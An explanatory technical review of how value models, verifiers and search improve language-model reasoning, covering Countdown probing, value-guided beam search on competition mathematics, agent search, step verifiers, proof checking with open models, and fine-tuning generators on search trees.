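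*ChainSearch* trained a model with 3 million parameters on written searches for solutions to six-number Countdown puzzles, with each return to an earlier state marked. A program labelled each state exactly, according to whether forward steps alone could still reach the target. Linear classifiers could then predict from the model's activations whether the current state was solvable and whether the final answer would be right. Near the end of a search, the final-answer classifier ranked a successful attempt above a failed one about 94% of the time.

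The researchers also tried to improve the model's reasoning by pushing its activations in directions associated with correctness. In one of the better results, this corrected 5 of 256 answers and made 3 correct answers wrong. A generator can therefore contain information about whether a search is on track even if changing its activations in this way does little to improve its answers. A search program could still use the classifiers' scores to choose between branches, which these experiments did not test.

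### Reasoning that goes back on itself

In a tree search, each step has a clear end, and a bad step can't be undone on that branch. A reasoning model may instead write 4 + 9 = 13, try a few combinations of 10, 13 and 13 without success, and return to the original numbers. A labelling scheme that marks everything after the first error as wrong would mark the rest of this trace as wrong, even if it contains a correct solution.

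Solvability is also of little use here, because a model that can backtrack can still reach 24 from almost any point. A detour mainly uses up tokens. If each attempt takes 1,000 tokens and independently succeeds 30% of the time, a model with 5,000 tokens left has an 83% chance of solving the puzzle. If it uses 3,000 of them on a dead end, its chance falls to 51%. A value model can capture this difference because it predicts the chance of success within the remaining tokens.

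*On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) describes real traces that waste space, some by getting stuck in unproductive loops and others by switching back and forth between ideas before reaching the right answer. It is also unclear what unit an evaluator should score. Splitting a trace at line breaks is easy, but a long trace has so many that running several rollouts from each would take far too much computation.

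### Value-guided search

*Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, from May 2025, avoids defining steps. Its value model can score a trace at any token, and the search uses those scores only once every 4,096 tokens. The researchers built the training data as follows:

1. They took 94,000 mathematics problems and removed those with ambiguous or uncheckable answers, which left about 50,000.
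2. Four reasoning models, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and ranging from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, wrote a total of 14 traces for each problem.
3. The researchers cut each trace at four random points, and the smallest model continued from each cut to the end.
4. A program labelled each of these 56 completions as correct, incorrect or incomplete, where "incomplete" means that the model ran out of space.
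5. The researchers dropped the roughly 10% of problems on which every completion failed. This left 2.5 million traces, with over 30 billion tokens.

The value model has 1.5 billion parameters and predicts the probabilities that a completion will be labelled correct, wrong or incomplete. If a quarter of the completions from similar prefixes are correct, a quarter are wrong and half are incomplete, the best predictions are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. The value is the predicted probability of a correct completion. Because the smallest model wrote all the completions, the value estimates that model's chance of success, even when a larger model wrote the prefix.

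The program uses beam search over blocks. With a budget of N, it keeps N/2 partial traces, generates two continuations of up to 4,096 tokens for each, and keeps the best half of the results. Larger budgets work better when divided among several independent searches. The program then adds up the values of the finished solutions that share an answer and returns the answer with the highest total. Two solutions with the answer 50 and values of 0.5 and 0.6 would beat one with the answer 60 and a value of 0.9.

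The test consisted of 120 problems from four American school competitions held in 2024 and 2025. The 1.5-billion-parameter generator averaged 19.4% with a single answer and 39.7% with a plain majority vote over 256 answers. The table shows what each evaluator added with the same budget.

| Evaluator | Vote weighted by its scores | Guided search, then weighted vote |
|---|---|---|
| Value model, 1.5B | 43.2% | 45.7% |
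| Preference model trained on the same data, 1.5B | 40.6% | 42.3% |
| Math-Shepherd PRM, 7B | 41.2% | 41.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math PRM, 7B | 39.8% | 40.2% |

Voting accounts for most of the improvement over a single answer. Weighting the votes by value adds 3.5 points, and guiding the search adds another 2.5 points, about three of the 120 problems. A separate test gives better evidence that guidance helps: accuracy was lower at every budget when the program chose blocks at random but kept the value-weighted vote. Guiding the search showed no such benefit when the program returned the single highest-scored solution instead of voting.

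The two existing PRMs are nearly five times as large as the value model but hardly improved on a plain vote. They were trained on short, tidy solutions, which probably prepared them poorly for long traces full of false starts. The value model also beat the preference model of the same size trained on the same data, so the training target matters too.

This guidance is much coarser than in a step-level search. Guided solutions averaged 11,219 tokens, fewer than three full blocks, so the search used the value model to choose only a few times along each path. Smaller blocks gave worse results. They require more choices, and each choice can discard a good trace, perhaps before it contains enough evidence to judge. Some of the benefit may also come from avoiding traces that never finish. The unguided generator's responses averaged 12,793 tokens, and up to half of them hit the length limit.

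Guidance from the value model beat plain voting by 6.0 points with the 1.5-billion-parameter generator, 5.9 with a 7-billion one and 1.4 with a 14-billion one. On the 2025 AIME, one of the four competitions, guidance lowered the largest generator's score from 67.0% to 59.6%. The paper suggests that the larger model's traces were becoming unfamiliar to the value model. Budgets also fell from 256 to 128 and 64 as the generators grew, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of this unfamiliarity. The obvious remedy is to retrain the value model on completions from a stronger model, but this has to be repeated as generators improve.

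The paper also reports that the guided 14-billion-parameter model scored 61.0%, about the same as the full DeepSeek-R1 at 60.8%. The smaller system had a budget of 64 generations per problem while R1 gave one answer, so the result shows how much extra computation can improve a small model's score, not that the two are equally capable.

### Agents

Agent tasks have the clear steps that long reasoning lacks, because each action ends when the environment responds. Both kinds of evaluator have helped with agents. A small trained evaluator roughly matched GPT-4o on WebShop when GPT-4o proposed the actions, and LLM-as-a-Verifier raised success on TauBench and Terminal-Bench by choosing among nine actions at a time.

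In *KARL* (2026), Databricks applied value-guided search to agents that answer questions by searching a collection of documents, again with a small value model. The task suits value-guided search because queries don't change the collection, whereas an action such as a purchase can't easily be undone. But the answers are harder to score than answers to competition problems. In one of *KARL*'s tests, the agent has to find every item that meets a condition, about 15 per question on average, and gets credit for each correct one. An evaluator for such a task must predict a likely score, unless someone decides how complete an answer must be to count as a success.

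### Better solving without better checking

A value model needs retraining when the generator changes, but a generator that judges its own work might improve at generating and judging together. *Guided Verifier* (Sun, Liu et al., 2026) tested this on questions that combine text with images. A solver writes one step at a time, and a verifier marks each step as valid or invalid and writes guidance for the next one. Both start from the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-VL.

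The researchers trained a dedicated verifier on 2,792 dialogues in which a guide corrects a solver's mistakes. GPT-4o labelled the steps by judging each one ten times, and the researchers kept only steps on which at least seven judgements agreed. For comparison, they used the solver itself as the verifier, with checkpoints from five stages of its reinforcement learning. The table gives the accuracy of solver and verifier working together on visual questions from MathVerse, MathVista and MMMU.

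| Verifier | MathVerse | MathVista geometry | MathVista algebra | MMMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solver before reinforcement learning | 49.6% | 76.4% | 75.8% | 69.6% |
| Solver after 60 training steps | 46.9% | 76.9% | 74.4% | 66.1% |
| After 120 | 49.5% | 77.4% | 75.1% | 68.9% |
| After 180 | 48.6% | 76.9% | 75.4% | 65.7% |
| After 240 | 49.4% | 77.9% | 76.2% | 67.2% |
| Specially trained verifier | 51.1% | 77.9% | 76.5% | 72.1% |
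| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no special training | 53.6% | 79.3% | 78.7% | 65.0% |

Reinforcement learning did not make the solver a clearly better verifier. After training, the solver's results as a verifier were slightly better on MathVista's geometry and algebra questions but worse on MMMU. This fits what Yu, Xia and colleagues found in much smaller models, where training on final answers mostly taught the models to approve more steps.

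The paper's conclusion that checking is a separate ability is stronger than its evidence for special training. On MathVista's geometry questions, the trained verifier beats the original model by three questions out of 208. MMMU is the only set where its lead over the final solver is unlikely to be due to chance. The table also measures the accuracy of the solver and verifier together, so a verifier could score well by giving useful hints even if it often misjudged steps. Gemini 2.5 Flash did better than the trained verifier on three of the four sets, so a much more capable model may check better without special training, even if 240 steps of reinforcement learning make little difference.

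### Checking mathematical proofs

In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) directly measured how well models check proofs. They tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and four open models with 20 to 122 billion parameters on proofs of olympiad-level problems from three collections. Language models had written the proofs, and human experts had graded them. In the two collections marked out of 7, only proofs that scored 7 counted as correct.

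The main measure was *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of flawed proofs rejected. It ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers also measured consistency by asking for each verdict three times and counting how often all three agreed. The open models were up to 25% less consistent.

The open models' main weakness was accepting flawed proofs. On average, their false acceptance rate was 13.3 points higher than the leading models', while their false rejection rate was 1.1 points higher. Sometimes a model repeated a faulty argument and approved it. Other times it filled in a missing justification itself and graded the proof as if the proof had included it.

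The wording of the prompt could matter more than the choice of model. A strict prompt that required step-by-step checking lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3% because it led the model to reject many correct proofs. Naik and colleagues therefore used a coding agent to search for prompts that target particular mistakes. With one of these, the model tries to repair the proof and rejects it if it needs repairs, which uses the model's habit of filling gaps to detect errors. With 12 such prompts, GPT-OSS-120B found all but a few of the errors in 140 flawed proofs. But with some of them it also rejected more than a third of correct proofs, so those prompts were too strict to use alone.

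The final method calls the model 12 times, five times with a general grading prompt and seven times with specialised ones, and the program accepts a proof if at least eight verdicts are favourable. On one collection, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2% and its consistency from 76.8% to 92.0%, about level with the leading models. The researchers tuned the prompts on GPT-OSS-120B, but the same prompts also improved the other open models.

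This is good evidence that checking a finished proof doesn't require the strongest available solver. However, the small model gets 12 calls and the leading models get one, so the comparison isn't at equal computation. An accuracy of 85% also isn't enough when correct proofs are rare. If one proof in ten is correct and the checker is right 85% of the time on both correct and incorrect proofs, only 39% of the proofs it accepts are correct. At 87.7% accuracy, the share is still only 44%.

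Sun et al. and Naik et al. agree that a model can become much better at checking without becoming better at solving, either through training on examples of errors or through better instructions. Neither study shows that a small model can judge an unfinished proof's chance of success, as a search requires.

### Training the search into the generator

All of these methods run an evaluator while the generator works. The alternative is to use search and checking only during training, so that the generator learns to write a good solution in one pass. Ni and colleagues did this in a paper now titled *Offline Learning and Forgetting*.

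They collected solution attempts from several sources, including single chains of thought, Tree of Thoughts, Monte Carlo tree search and ordinary search programs with an exact checker. They split each search tree into separate paths from start to finish, labelled each path as successful or failed, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B to imitate the successes and avoid the failures. The loss is

(1 − α) × average of −log π(good path) + α × average of −log(1 − π(bad path))

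where π is the probability that the generator gives to a path. The weight α has to be small because good and bad paths often begin the same way. Suppose 13 − 9 = 4 opens equally many successes and failures. The loss then pushes its probability towards 1 − α. With α = 0.5, the model would learn to avoid this useful opening half of the time. Ni and colleagues tried values from 0.001 down to 0.000001.

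They trained on 500,000 four-number Countdown puzzles, none with a target of 24, and tested on 1,000 new Countdown puzzles and the usual 100 hard Game of 24 puzzles. Times are total minutes on one A100 GPU.

| Training and method | Countdown | Minutes | Game of 24 | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning, one answer | 6.2% | 1.0 | 6% | 0.1 |
| No fine-tuning, Tree of Thoughts | 25% | 90 | 28% | 6.5 |
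| Imitating the model's own successes, one answer | 32.5% | 0.5 | 16% | 0.1 |
| Full method, one answer | 57.4% | 0.5 | 42% | 0.1 |
| Full method, Tree of Thoughts | 28.6% | 153 | 24% | 13 |

After training, the model solved more than twice as many Countdown puzzles with one answer per puzzle as the original model had with Tree of Thoughts, and it took 1/180 of the time. That figure doesn't include the time spent on data collection and fine-tuning, so the method makes most sense for a task that will come up many times.

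Most of the improvement came from better examples. Imitating successes from the ordinary search programs, without penalizing failures, already gave 56.1% on Countdown, and adding the penalty raised this to 57.1%. The method therefore still needs an exact checker, but only during training.

Ni and colleagues compared their method with searches in which the 7-billion-parameter model judged its own steps, a weak form of search for a model of that size. They did not compare it with search using a trained value model. On the Game of 24, the OVM search of Yu, Gao and Wang reached 78.7% with 20 sampled paths and an older generator, well above the 42% reported by Ni and colleagues. The systems had different training data, so the gap doesn't show which approach is better, but a good evaluator clearly had room to help.

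Training the search into the generator can also damage its ability to evaluate states. At the learning rate Qwen's developers used, the fine-tuned model's success with tree search fell almost to zero. Ni and colleagues suggest that the model loses some of this ability because imitating finished solutions gives it no practice at judging states. A much lower learning rate preserved more of the ability but made single answers less accurate. No single model did well at both, so the table's single-answer and search results for the full method come from separately fine-tuned versions. Adding search later to a generator trained this way may require a separate evaluator.
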